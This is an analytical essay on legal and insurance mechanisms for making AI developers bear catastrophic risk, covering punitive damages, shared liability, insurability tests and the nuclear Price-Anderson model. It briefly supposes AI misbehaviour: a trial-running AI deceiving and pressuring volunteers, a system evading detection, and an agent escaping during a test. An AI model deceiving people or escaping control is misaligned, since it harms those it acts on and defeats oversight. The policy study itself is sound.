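Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, measured how much this protection affects pollution. The US Superfund law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Some federal appeals courts used to hold a parent company liable for an insolvent subsidiary's cleanup if the parent had the ability to control the subsidiary. In United States v. Bestfoods, the Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had directly run the polluting facility. The ruling gave parents new protection in the regions those courts covered, while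 parents in other regions already had similar protection. Akey and Appel therefore compared plants in the two kinds of region before and after the ruling, including plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies.

In the five years after the decision, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than other plants. They also made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. Output did not detectably change, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less care rather than more production. The effects were concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's model predicts. Another study, reported in Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*,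 found that each additional layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. The link may not be causal, because companies in dirtier businesses may have more reason to add layers.

Texas tested the opposite change by making it harder for oil and gas producers to escape liability through bankruptcy. From 2001 the state required them to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based the premium on a producer's ability to pay for environmental damage and its safety record. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to compare how small and large producers responded. The small ones produced less, and their environmental record improved substantially. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records, and some high-cost drilling that may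 have been doing society more harm than good ended. Small producers had apparently been drilling too much and taking too little care, as Shavell's theory predicts for companies that cannot pay.

Companies can also sell a liability to someone who will never pay it. An oil or gas well that has stopped producing must be plugged (sealed), which typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to pass to low-revenue companies, and that owners were less likely to plug a well after it had been transferred. Ford School's *Large profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* reports 20,000 to 30,000 transfers a year in the four states studied. Not every sale is an attempt to avoid plugging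 costs, since some buyers may just have lower running costs.

These studies are fairly good evidence that companies take less care when they won't have to pay for the harm they cause. They are weaker evidence of how large the effect would be for AI. Pollution and unplugged wells are common, many companies could pay for them, and the 5–9% increase in toxic waste is moderate. An AI catastrophe would be rarer, and the harm could exceed the developer's assets by a much larger factor.

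### Punitive damages after warning incidents

The most obvious remedy is to require companies to hold more assets. Shavell objected in 1986 that a minimum asset requirement excludes injurers who could pay for the harm they expect to cause but not for the worst harm they might cause, and Shavell (2005) returns to this drawback. A rule that every frontier developer must own $1 trillion would shut down the developer in the example, even though it earns $20 billion a year and could easily afford the $500 million of yearly expected harm that remains after it takes the precaution. Compulsory insurance would charge the developer for expected harm, if an insurer were willing to sell the policy.

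Courts cannot collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or destroys the legal system. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) therefore proposes that courts make developers pay for the risk of such a catastrophe in advance, by adding punitive damages when a developer causes a smaller incident that signals the risk.

In Weil's example, a company puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial for a risky drug. Unable to recruit enough volunteers honestly, the system deceives or pressures people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. Their injuries are limited, and the company can pay for them. But the system pursued its goal by means nobody had approved, and the company could not have been sure beforehand that the failure would be so limited. If releasing the system had carried a 1 in 1 million chance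 of human extinction, the company would owe a millionth of the cost of extinction on top of ordinary compensation.

Weil gives a formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* for the share of the punitive award, *S*, that a particular plaintiff would receive:

*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

*N* is the expected harm for which victims could never collect, estimated as of when the developer trained or released the system. *CP* is the plaintiff's compensation, and *CT* is the total expected harm for which victims could collect. *EP* measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the uncollectable risk. It is 1 if measures that halve the injury also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the risk by only a tenth. *EA* is the average of this measure over all harms for which victims could collect.

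In the running example, total expected harm without the precaution is $1 billion a year. Victims could collect at most $50 billion after a catastrophe. At an annual probability of 1 in 1,000, that covers $50 million of the expected harm, so the uncovered part, *N*, is $950 million. Suppose one kind of warning incident also has a 2% chance of happening each year, and the precaution halves that chance too. The harm from an incident is then 50 times the expected annual harm from such incidents, so *CP/CT* is 50. *EP/EA* is 1 because there is only one kind of incident. The award is $950 million × 50, or $47.5 billion.

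An award of that size fully restores the developer's incentive to take the precaution. Without the precaution, the developer expects to pay $950 million a year in punitive damages and $50 million a year for catastrophes. The precaution halves both amounts, so it is worth $500 million a year to the developer, the same as to society. But the award works only if the developer can pay it, and the rarer the warning incidents, the larger the award must be.

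| Yearly chance of a warning incident | Award needed | Most the developer can pay | Value of the precaution to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $47.5 billion | $50 billion | $500 million |
| 1% | $95 billion | $50 billion | $275 million |
| 0.5% | $190 billion | $50 billion | $150 million |

At 0.5% the developer would not buy the precaution, because the break-even point is 0.7%. So the judgment-proof problem returns whenever warnings are rare compared with the harm they are meant to represent. All of these figures ignore the ordinary compensation for the warning incident, which must come out of the same $50 billion.

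The result also depends on how courts read *CT*. Weil defines it as expected harm, but then says that estimating it means finding out how much harm the system has actually done. On that second reading, a lone plaintiff's compensation equals *CT*, so the ratio is 1 and the award is only $950 million. With a 2% chance of having to pay it, the developer expects to lose $19 million a year. The precaution would halve both the award and the chance of having to pay it, which would save the developer only about $14 million a year. The two readings agree only if a warning incident is certain to happen. A legislature that adopted the formula would need to specify that *CT* means expected harm.

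The break-ins of 2026 suggest that warnings may be quite common. If the developer in the example caused one suitable incident every year, the award would need to be only $950 million. But an incident can trigger punitive damages only if somebody first wins an ordinary claim for damages, and none of the three main lawsuits over the break-ins is such a claim.

### Obstacles in law and proof

Existing US law allows punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says this standard requires worse conduct than ordinary negligence, which will itself be hard to prove against an AI developer. Weil wants to drop the requirement because compensation can be too small to deter a company whether or not anyone was reckless, but does not expect judges to agree. Shavell and the economist Mitchell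 Polinsky long ago argued for basing punitive damages on the chance that an injurer escapes liability, but courts did not adopt their approach.

A state legislature could change the rule by statute, but Weil admits that legislatures that reform tort law almost always make it harder to sue. Weil hopes that if a government becomes worried enough about AI to consider banning large training runs, making developers pay for the risk will look moderate by comparison. Weil has kept to the idea, and Harvard College (2026) announced a talk that February on combining punitive damages with strict liability and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

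The US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits punitive awards, and a statute could not override it. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. If a warning incident caused $500 million of damage, a punitive award of $47.5 billion would be 95 times the compensation. The ratio would fall to nine only if the incident caused about $5.3 billion of damage, and compensation and punitive damages together would then exceed the developer's $50 billion.

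The Court has sometimes been more flexible. In TXO v. Alliance (1993), it upheld a $10 million award for a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. That reasoning supports Weil's proposal, but in Philip Morris v. Williams (2007) the Court barred juries from punishing a defendant for injuries to people who were not part of the lawsuit. Most of the $950 million in the example represents possible harm to such people. Weil thinks that setting the awards in advance by statute might satisfy much of the Court's concern, since companies would know what they were risking. But fair notice is only one of the Court's concerns, and the conflict with its rulings seems to be the proposal's most serious legal weakness.

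Even if the law allowed the awards, a jury would have to estimate the expected harm from a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a model could cause one. For each, they would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that a capable model would do it. Adding up the expected harm gives a minimum for *N*, because the list will miss some dangers. The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it when the developer released the model, ignoring the later failure. Experts for each side would probably give the jury very different estimates. If a jury believed that the yearly risk in the example was 1 in 10,000, its award would be $4.75 billion instead of $47.5 billion.

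The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a fixed formula that would leave less to the jury. Damages would rise with the number of items an incident matched on a list of danger signs. Weil considers the list arbitrary and many of its items too vague for a yes or no answer. Weil also thinks juries need not be accurate as long as they are not biased in one direction, because a developer responds to the award it expects on average.

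This would be a good answer if developers could pay any award. Suppose half of all juries would award $95 billion and the other half nothing. The average award is $47.5 billion, as the formula requires, but a developer with $50 billion would pay only $25 billion on average. Awards that are too high cannot make up for awards that are too low once the high ones exceed what the company owns.

In almost every US state, relatives can sue for what they lost when someone died, but nobody can sue for the value of the life to the person who died. Weil points out that, applied strictly, this rule would set damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero, because no relatives would be left to suffer a loss. Weil doubts that a court persuaded on every other point would apply the rule that strictly, but recommends a statute to correct it because it would also undervalue the harm from smaller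 disasters.

### Companies that suppress the warnings

Punitive damages could lead a developer to prevent warning incidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. The developer might, for instance, train a model not to deceive patients in clinical trials without fixing whatever made the model deceptive. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and argues that awards should therefore depend heavily on *EP*, which measures how closely the injury is connected with the larger risk. Developers would then gain most from preventing the kinds of incident whose prevention also makes a catastrophe less likely.

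The formula also guards against a developer making warning incidents rarer without reducing *N*. Doing so lowers the expected harm *CT*, which raises the award for each remaining incident, so the developer saves nothing in punitive damages unless it eliminates the incidents entirely.

Limited assets also undermine this safeguard. Suppose the developer cuts the chance of a warning incident from 2% to 1% but leaves the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. The formula raises the award from $47.5 billion to $95 billion, but the developer can pay only $50 billion. Its expected punitive damages fall from $950 million to $500 million a year, so it would spend up to $450 million a year to hide the symptom. The real precaution would save it $500 million, but the developer would still choose suppression if that were much cheaper.

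Some catastrophes may come without warning. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, raised the case of a very capable system that either behaves well or does something terrible and gets away with it. Weil replied that such a system might still make a failed attempt first, or might pursue a narrow goal without caring whether it was caught later. These incidents can influence a developer before they happen, because a developer that thinks one is likely will already be trying to prevent it. But Weil concedes that dangers with no near misses require other policies.

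### Making the other developers pay the rest

Friedman would raise the amount at stake by making the rest of the industry pay what the responsible company cannot. The proposal follows the example of guaranty associations, through which a state's other insurers cover the claims against an insurer that fails. After an AI catastrophe, the responsible developer would pay first, and all other frontier developers would share the remainder in proportion to their riskiness. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from factors such as a company's computing power, model size and AI revenue.

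Suppose five developers have $50 billion each. Together they could pay $250 billion, so a precaution at one of them would save the group 1/2,000 × $250 billion, or $125 million a year, which is $25 million for each company. Even if the four competitors contributed everything they saved, the group would be $75 million short of the precaution's $200 million cost. It would take eight such companies, with $400 billion between them, to break even.

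If five companies shared liability, victims of a $1 trillion loss would receive $250 billion instead of $50 billion. But one company's accident could then bankrupt all five. If each company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such an accident each year, sharing liability raises each one's yearly chance of ruin to about 1 in 200, and most of that risk comes from the other four companies' decisions.

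Friedman thinks this exposure is useful because it gives each company a reason to watch the others and press them to be careful. The companies could agree on safety practices and outside audits, with an exemption from competition law if necessary. It is uncertain how much pressure they would apply, because each competitor in the example gains only $25 million a year from the precaution, compared with a yearly margin of $20 billion, and each might leave the watching to the others. Friedman also wants safer companies to owe less, but the formula for dividing the bill uses computing power and revenue, which measure a company's size and don't change when it takes a precaution.

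Sharing liability could do more to encourage safety research that benefits everyone. Suppose that $600 million a year of research would halve the risk at all five companies. If each were liable only for its own accidents, the research would save each company $25 million, or $125 million in total. With shared liability, it would save each about $125 million, or $625 million in total, slightly more than it costs. No company would fund the research alone, but all five would be better off if they agreed to split the cost.

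Sharing liability creates moral hazard, since a developer may be less careful if its competitors will pay part of the damages. Friedman's main answer is to make the others pay only after the responsible company has spent everything it has, so that it loses as much as it would today. Friedman also considers exceptions for a company whose failure would itself be dangerous, for example because it was close to an important safety discovery or because a less scrupulous buyer might acquire its technology. Judgment-proof companies already leave the excess cost to their victims, and this plan would shift it to other companies, which are better able to object.

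Friedman acknowledges that the plan also has every weakness of the liability law it relies on. Competitors owe nothing until a court has held the first company liable. If victims could prove only 40% of their cases, the precaution would be worth $50 million a year to the five companies combined.

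## Whether insurers can cover and police catastrophic AI risk

Insurance is a much older way to put more money behind a developer's obligations than sharing liability among competitors. Under liability insurance, a company pays a yearly premium and the insurer pays the damages that courts award against the company, up to a limit. To avoid losing money, the insurer must charge at least its expected payout. For the developer in the running example, $20 billion of cover against an accident with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 would cost at least $20 million a year, plus something for the insurer's expenses, profit and uncertainty.

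An insured developer pays a premium every year, whether or not an accident happens, so even a manager who would ignore a remote disaster must budget for the premium. Trout (2024) adds in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that a premium makes overconfident developers pay according to someone else's estimate of the danger. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI products, and so has a stake in the argument, although AIUC did not fund the research.

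### Moral hazard and the insurer's tools

Insurance also creates moral hazard, as shared liability does, and the problem is worst for accidents that the policy covers in full. If a smaller accident caused $10 billion in damages, a developer with $20 billion of cover would pay none of them itself. It would have little financial reason to prevent the accident if its premium stayed the same whatever it did. The problem hardly arises for the trillion-dollar accident, because the victims could still claim $980 billion after the insurer had paid, and the developer would lose its own $50 billion just as it would without insurance.

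Insurers have several ways to encourage customers to take care. They can make the customer pay the first part of every loss, charge careful customers less, send inspectors, or refuse to cover anyone who lacks a particular safeguard. They can also refuse to pay a customer who broke the policy's terms, though in liability insurance this may leave the victims without money. Some insurers also fund safety research or lobby for stricter regulation of their own customers.

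*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by three AIUC staff (Trout, Dattani and Kvist), gives examples of insurers improving safety. Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, founded in Philadelphia in 1752, encouraged people to build in brick. American insurers later paid for a laboratory that tested electrical goods, and in 1959 they set up an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Deaths per mile driven fell by 90% over the twentieth century, but roads, medicine and federal rules also improved, so it is hard to say how much insurers contributed. Boomhower's study of Texas oil producers is better evidence that compulsory insurance can make companies more careful. In all these cases, though, accidents were common enough for insurers to learn from them.

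### Nine tests of whether a risk is insurable

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, has applied them to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) summarises the results, and the full report (Geneva Association, 2026) gives the reasons for them.

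| Criterion | What insurers want | How generative AI compares |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that occur by chance, in a pattern insurers can identify | Failures are hard to predict without systematic testing |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case the insurer can survive | Fails: one fault could disrupt many businesses at once |
| Average loss | Moderate losses | Fails: fines and damages can be very large |
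| Loss frequency | Enough losses to estimate the risk | Little data so far, but probably enough in the medium term |
| Information | A customer who knows little more than the insurer | Fails: insurers struggle to check a customer's systems and safeguards |
| Premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty pushes the price up |
| Coverage limits | Limits high enough to satisfy customers | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
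| Public policy | Cover that fits society's values | Harmful or biased output may make cover unacceptable |
| Legality | Clear and settled law | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is the most detailed study of the American market, but it gives two conflicting accounts of this assessment. In its list of key judgments, CSIS says that AI fails the criterion for loss frequency, rather than the one for average loss, and is at risk on the other six. In its fuller discussion, CSIS agrees with the Geneva Association that AI fails on average loss, and says that five of the other criteria are under strain and one presents no serious problem.

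The difference matters less for catastrophes, because the Geneva Association was assessing the everyday risks of businesses that use AI, such as false output and copyright claims. Those losses may well become common enough to measure. But if five developers each had a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a trillion-dollar accident, the industry would average one such accident every 200 years. Insurers could not estimate the probability from past accidents, so catastrophic AI risk also fails the frequency test.

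Catastrophic AI risk also fails the test of maximum loss by a wider margin. Insurers rely on most customers not having an accident in the same year, because the premiums of those customers cover everyone else's claims. But thousands of companies use the same few AI models, so a fault in one model could hurt all of them at once. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who worries about a single mistake that leads to 1,000 or 10,000 claims.

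An insurer would learn very little about the next AI loss from the average of past ones, because the amounts vary so widely. CSIS lists cases that cost from 812 Canadian dollars, over bad advice from an airline's chatbot, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement.

Besides moral hazard, poor information causes what economists call adverse selection. The companies most eager to buy cover are often those that know their risk is high, and an insurer that cannot tell them apart from the others will set its price too low. Insurers also know little about the most powerful models. When Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, the restriction also kept underwriters (the people who decide what to insure and at what price) from examining it.

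Insurance may still be possible. The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective, and insurers have covered other risks that scored poorly on such tests. The association also surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers. More than 90% said they needed cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, a result the association treats with caution.

### What insurers would cover in 2026

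American insurers made it easier in 2026 to avoid AI claims. A standard clause that took effect in January lets them exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies, which businesses buy mainly to cover claims for injury and property damage. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year. State insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of such requests, according to an April news report that CSIS cites. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over any "actual or alleged" use of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone might remove coverage.

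Insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved, and AIG said it had no plans to use the one it had obtained. Other insurers, however, did use theirs. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August, with no replacement cover on sale in the ordinary state-regulated market. A month later, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) warned that brokers might not yet have noticed the gaps in their clients' cover. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude AI, and the company that writes the industry's standard clauses confirmed that month that it was drafting one for AI agents. But John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said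 broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

One widely used chart makes insurers' retreat from AI risk look larger than it is. It compares 14 kinds of AI loss with eight types of business insurance and shows full or limited cover in only about a fifth of the combinations. But the chart adapts work that Aon published in 2023, before most of the new exclusions, and many of the gaps are unsurprising because, for example, employment insurance isn't meant to cover patent disputes.

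The AI exclusions also affect coverage for catastrophes less than coverage for ordinary accidents. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Most catastrophic losses from AI would therefore have been uninsured even before insurers added exclusions for AI.

Developers can buy only limited cover. Specialist policies stop at $25 million to $50 million per customer, and AIUC offers the highest limit. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive can help a company set aside its own money for losses, but it brings in no outside money or outside judgement of the risk.

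Trout derives the $20 billion limit on commercial cover from the largest existing policies, which insure airlines and nuclear operators for a few billion dollars each. Some companies hold several of these policies. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital, so one trillion-dollar accident would use up nearly all of it.

Under strict liability, the precaution is already worth $25 million a year to the developer. If the insurer knew the true risk and halved the premium for a developer that took the precaution, insurance would add the following:

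| Cover | Premium that just covers expected payouts | Yearly saving from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million (AIUC's largest policy) | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| $300 million (OpenAI's reported cover) | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| $20 billion (Trout's commercial ceiling) | $20 million | $10 million |

Even the largest policy raises the value of the precaution only from $25 million to $35 million, and the precaution costs $200 million.

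The insurer has no reason to insist on the precaution either. It can lose at most $20 billion, so its position is much like that of a developer that can lose at most $50 billion. The precaution would cost the developer $200 million but reduce the insurer's expected payout by only $10 million a year.

Trout accepts that insurers cannot cover the worst disasters, but expects measures against the largest insurable ones to reduce the risk of uninsurable ones too, to the extent that the two risks are correlated. If the same precaution also halved a 1 in 50 yearly chance of a $20 billion accident, it would save the insurer another $200 million a year on average, enough to make the insurer want it. Like Weil's proposal for punitive damages, the case for insurance as a safeguard against extreme disasters therefore depends heavily on there being smaller accidents with the same causes.

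### The record of cyber insurance

Insurers have sold cover against hacking and data breaches since the late 1990s. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude from this experience with cyber insurance that insurers are unlikely to make AI much safer.

Their first point is that insurers lacked good data. Companies had to report breaches of personal data but could keep most other attacks secret, so early policies covered little besides data breaches. When insurers collected their own records, hackers changed their methods and the records went out of date. Insurers were surprised by a surge of claims in 2019 and 2020 from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

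Insurers also failed to find out how well each customer protected itself. They mostly relied on long questionnaires, which showed whether a company used encryption but often not whether it had set it up properly. An insurer that asked for a thorough inspection risked losing the customer to a less demanding competitor. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue or industry, and a company that spent more on security often paid no less for insurance.

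Even with better inspections, cyber insurers would not have known which safeguards to require, because they had little evidence about what worked. This was partly because the lawyers they hired after an attack did not always want the details written down. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to face worse versions of these problems, and to do more to help customers avoid paying damages than to help them avoid accidents.

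Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced the risk fairly well overall. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet insurers paid out only 32% of that year's premiums in claims, below their usual target of 40% to 60%. Trout attributes the later surge in claims to the pandemic, because criminals took advantage of the rush to work from home. If the surge began in 2019, the pandemic can explain only part of it.

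This answers the charge that insurers cannot make money from cyber risk, but it does not answer Schwarcz and Wolff's main complaint, that insurers did not make their customers safer. Trout concedes that good overall results are weak evidence that each customer paid the right price, and that insurers protected their profits partly by excluding catastrophes from coverage.

Trout also replies that insurers can require a safeguard without knowing exactly how much it reduces the risk, as many cyber insurers now do with multi-factor authentication. Trout adds that even a crude premium can discourage a company from doing too much of something dangerous. If the premium rises when a developer releases models more widely, the developer has a reason to release them less widely, even if careful and careless developers pay the same. But if the premium were based on revenue, a developer would pay as much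 on revenue from a harmless translation tool as on the same revenue from an agent that can hack.

### A narrow mandate

Trout agrees that the ordinary insurance market will not handle catastrophic AI risk and wants the law to create a different one, but thinks a general insurance mandate would do little or nothing for safety. If the state required every company that builds or uses AI to buy $100 million of general cover, insurers would compete for market share, add exclusions, and wait for claims before working out what to charge. The largest developers would use their captives (insurers they own).

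Trout's preferred law would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to named catastrophic risks. Each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high financial strength rating. Captive insurers, which are owned by the companies they insure, would not count. The policy could not exclude weapons of mass destruction or the failure of critical infrastructure.

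Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. The government would therefore have to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the developers failed to agree, the government could force insurance companies to cover the risk jointly.

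Nearly all the well-known cases in which insurers made an industry safer involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders. These members know the business, can lend the insurer their engineers, and have reason to watch each other because they share the losses. A single insurer for the whole industry also keeps the benefit of any safety research it pays for, whereas an insurer with many competitors might make its customers safer and then lose them to a cheaper rival.

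Insurance is supposed to replace the judgement of overconfident AI developers with that of an outsider, but in a mutual, the developers would own the insurer. Trout relies on the required financial rating to stop them from setting premiums too low. That would help only if the rating agency understood AI risk better than they did.

Compulsory cover would also give the insurer power beyond setting prices. At 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, a hundred times the expected payout in the running example. The developer could afford this out of its $20 billion margin, but it could not legally operate if the insurer refused to cover it, so the insurer could demand almost any safeguard. This is close to the power of a licensing authority, and CSIS acknowledges that giving it to private companies that answer to no voters is uncomfortable. The insurer might also not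 use this power, since the precaution would lower its expected payout by only $1 million a year.

Trout would combine the mandate with strict liability. Courts judge negligence partly by industry custom, so under a negligence rule a single insurer might save money by keeping the whole industry's standards low. Most supporters of strict liability overlook the cost of duplicate insurance, which the tort scholar Mark Geistfeld describes in an abstract that the law professor Christopher Robinette has republished. Many victims already have health insurance or other cover. If the law makes AI companies pay more often, the companies must buy insurance against injuries that the victims' policies also cover, and consumers end up paying for both policies through higher prices. Strict liability could then leave the public worse off even if it prevented some accidents.

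Geistfeld's argument is strong for ordinary injuries, which are common and which health insurance mostly covers. It is much weaker for catastrophes, which victims' own insurers often exclude or could not pay for. If anything, his argument supports Trout's decision to leave everyday accidents out of the mandate.

### How the United States insures nuclear power

The closest existing model for insuring catastrophic AI risk is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Electricity companies would not build nuclear plants without insurance, and insurers would not cover a major accident on terms the companies could afford. Congress therefore limited what the industry could owe and required operators to buy cover. It has repeatedly renewed the law, most recently until 2065. The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to require AI companies to buy liability insurance modelled on the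 nuclear system.

The money for victims comes in layers:

- Each plant must have $500 million of liability insurance, the most that is commercially available. It comes from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies.
- If an accident at any plant costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments of at most about $25 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission last adjusted these sums for inflation in 2023. With about 95 reactors, this pool can raise roughly $15 billion, plus a small surcharge.
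- The industry's liability ends there, at about $16 billion in total.
- Beyond the cap, the law promises only that Congress will consider what further compensation is needed. In the early decades the government itself stood behind the first layer, but the industry pool has replaced it.

After a serious accident, victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. The operator's insurance pays even if a supplier was at fault, so victims do not have to work out which company to sue. This also lets insurers commit all their capacity to one policy instead of dividing it among many.

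There is good evidence that nuclear insurers understand the risk they cover. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly, and adds a surcharge for those it considers less safe. Trout reports that its ratings broadly agree with those of the federal regulator and the industry's own inspection body. In 1981 researchers inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years, and a 1992 review found that the insurers' estimate had been closer to the truth.

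It is harder to show that insurance made the plants safer. The best-known private safety body is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, under threat of tougher regulation. A mutual that insures nuclear plants requires its members to join. The institute once got a utility's top executives dismissed by showing its unheeded warnings to the company's board and the regulator. But the institute appeared more than twenty years after Price-Anderson, and federal inspectors were also watching the plants throughout. Insurance probably helped, but nobody can say how much.

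The cap is a subsidy, because operators do not pay for the risk of damage above it. Suppose each reactor had a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of causing an accident that cost $100 billion. About $84 billion of that would lie above the cap, so the subsidy would be $840,000 a year for each reactor. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant. But these figures depend on the probability of an accident, which is uncertain. The two estimates of reactor damage from around 1980 differed by a factor of 50, and if the chance of the $100 billion accident were 50 times higher, the subsidy would be $42 million. Part of the subsidy would exist without any cap, since few electricity companies could pay $100 billion.

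In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout proposes copying the main features for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for certain catastrophes and near-catastrophes, nobody else would be liable for them, and the law would cap damages and require insurance. Trout argues that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. The running example suggests otherwise, because a strictly liable developer would buy the precaution only if the cap were above $400 billion, which is far more than insurers could cover.

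CSIS doubts that the nuclear model fits. The United States has about a hundred reactors in known places under one regulator, and an accident at one plant is a single local event. Companies have built AI into millions of business processes, and a fault in one model could cause losses in thousands of places at once, with no obvious way to certify that they came from the same accident. The objection is persuasive for faults that spread through customers' businesses, but less persuasive for an accident at the developer itself, such as an agent escaping during a test. There, the source is one company, and the first question is how well it contained its own model.

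AI developers could adopt an industry pool like the nuclear one fairly easily, and it would resemble the shared liability that Friedman proposes. Five large developers could match the nuclear industry's $15 billion by contributing $3 billion each, but the pool would cover only 1.5% of a trillion-dollar loss.

### The state as insurer of last resort

Only governments could insure most of the remaining risk. They have stepped in before when private insurers withdrew. Britain created a reinsurance pool for terrorism in 1993, after IRA bombs in London, and the United States set up a federal scheme in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar scheme for AI, in which the insurance industry would bear catastrophic losses up to a fixed amount and the government would pay for losses above it.

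A government that covers the largest losses for free makes moral hazard worse. Trout suggests that it instead charge developers a premium based on their risk, which would work like a tax on risk. In the running example, the developer's own $50 billion and $20 billion of insurance leave $930 billion uncovered, so the government would charge $930 million a year. The precaution would halve that charge, saving the developer $465 million. Added to the $35 million the precaution was already worth to the developer, this comes to $500 million, exactly its value to society, so the developer would buy it.

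The obvious objection is that the premium would be a guess. If the government put the yearly risk at 1 in 10,000, it would charge $93 million, and the precaution would be worth only about $82 million in total to the developer. If it put the risk at 1 in 100, it would charge $9.3 billion, nearly half the developer's yearly margin. The industry would press officials hard to choose the lower estimate.

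Trout answers that insurers have done reasonably well with dangers they knew about but could not measure, such as reactor accidents, and badly with dangers they had not thought of. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, most American insurers included terrorism in business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and Chicago's O'Hare Airport afterwards paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Life insurers, who had long planned for epidemics, came through COVID-19 fairly well, while insurers who covered lost business income took heavy losses from lockdowns. Insurers now at least know about catastrophic AI risk, though they may not have thought of some of the ways it could happen.

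Trout also points out that a regulator would find the risk just as hard to judge. This is true, but the regulator may not need to judge it as precisely. To decide whether to require the $200 million precaution, it only needs to know whether the yearly risk is above 1 in 2,500. An official who believes the risk is 1 in 1,000 and one who believes it is 1 in 100 would both require the precaution, although the premiums they would charge differ by a factor of ten. When a useful precaution is already known, requiring it is easier than pricing the risk. A premium works better when nobody outside the company knows which precaution to require, because it rewards any measure the insurer can verify.

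State backing also raises the question of why taxpayers should stand behind private companies. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, notes that governments which compensate people injured by vaccines, or which support nuclear power, can point to a clear public benefit, but doubts that all AI products offer one. Many victims of an AI catastrophe might also live abroad, where a national scheme might not reach them. Supporters of state backing often have aims other than safety. CSIS wants insurance partly so that American companies will adopt AI faster, and China issued guidelines in March 2026 that use insurance to promote AI and other technologies. A scheme meant to promote AI will tend to keep premiums low.

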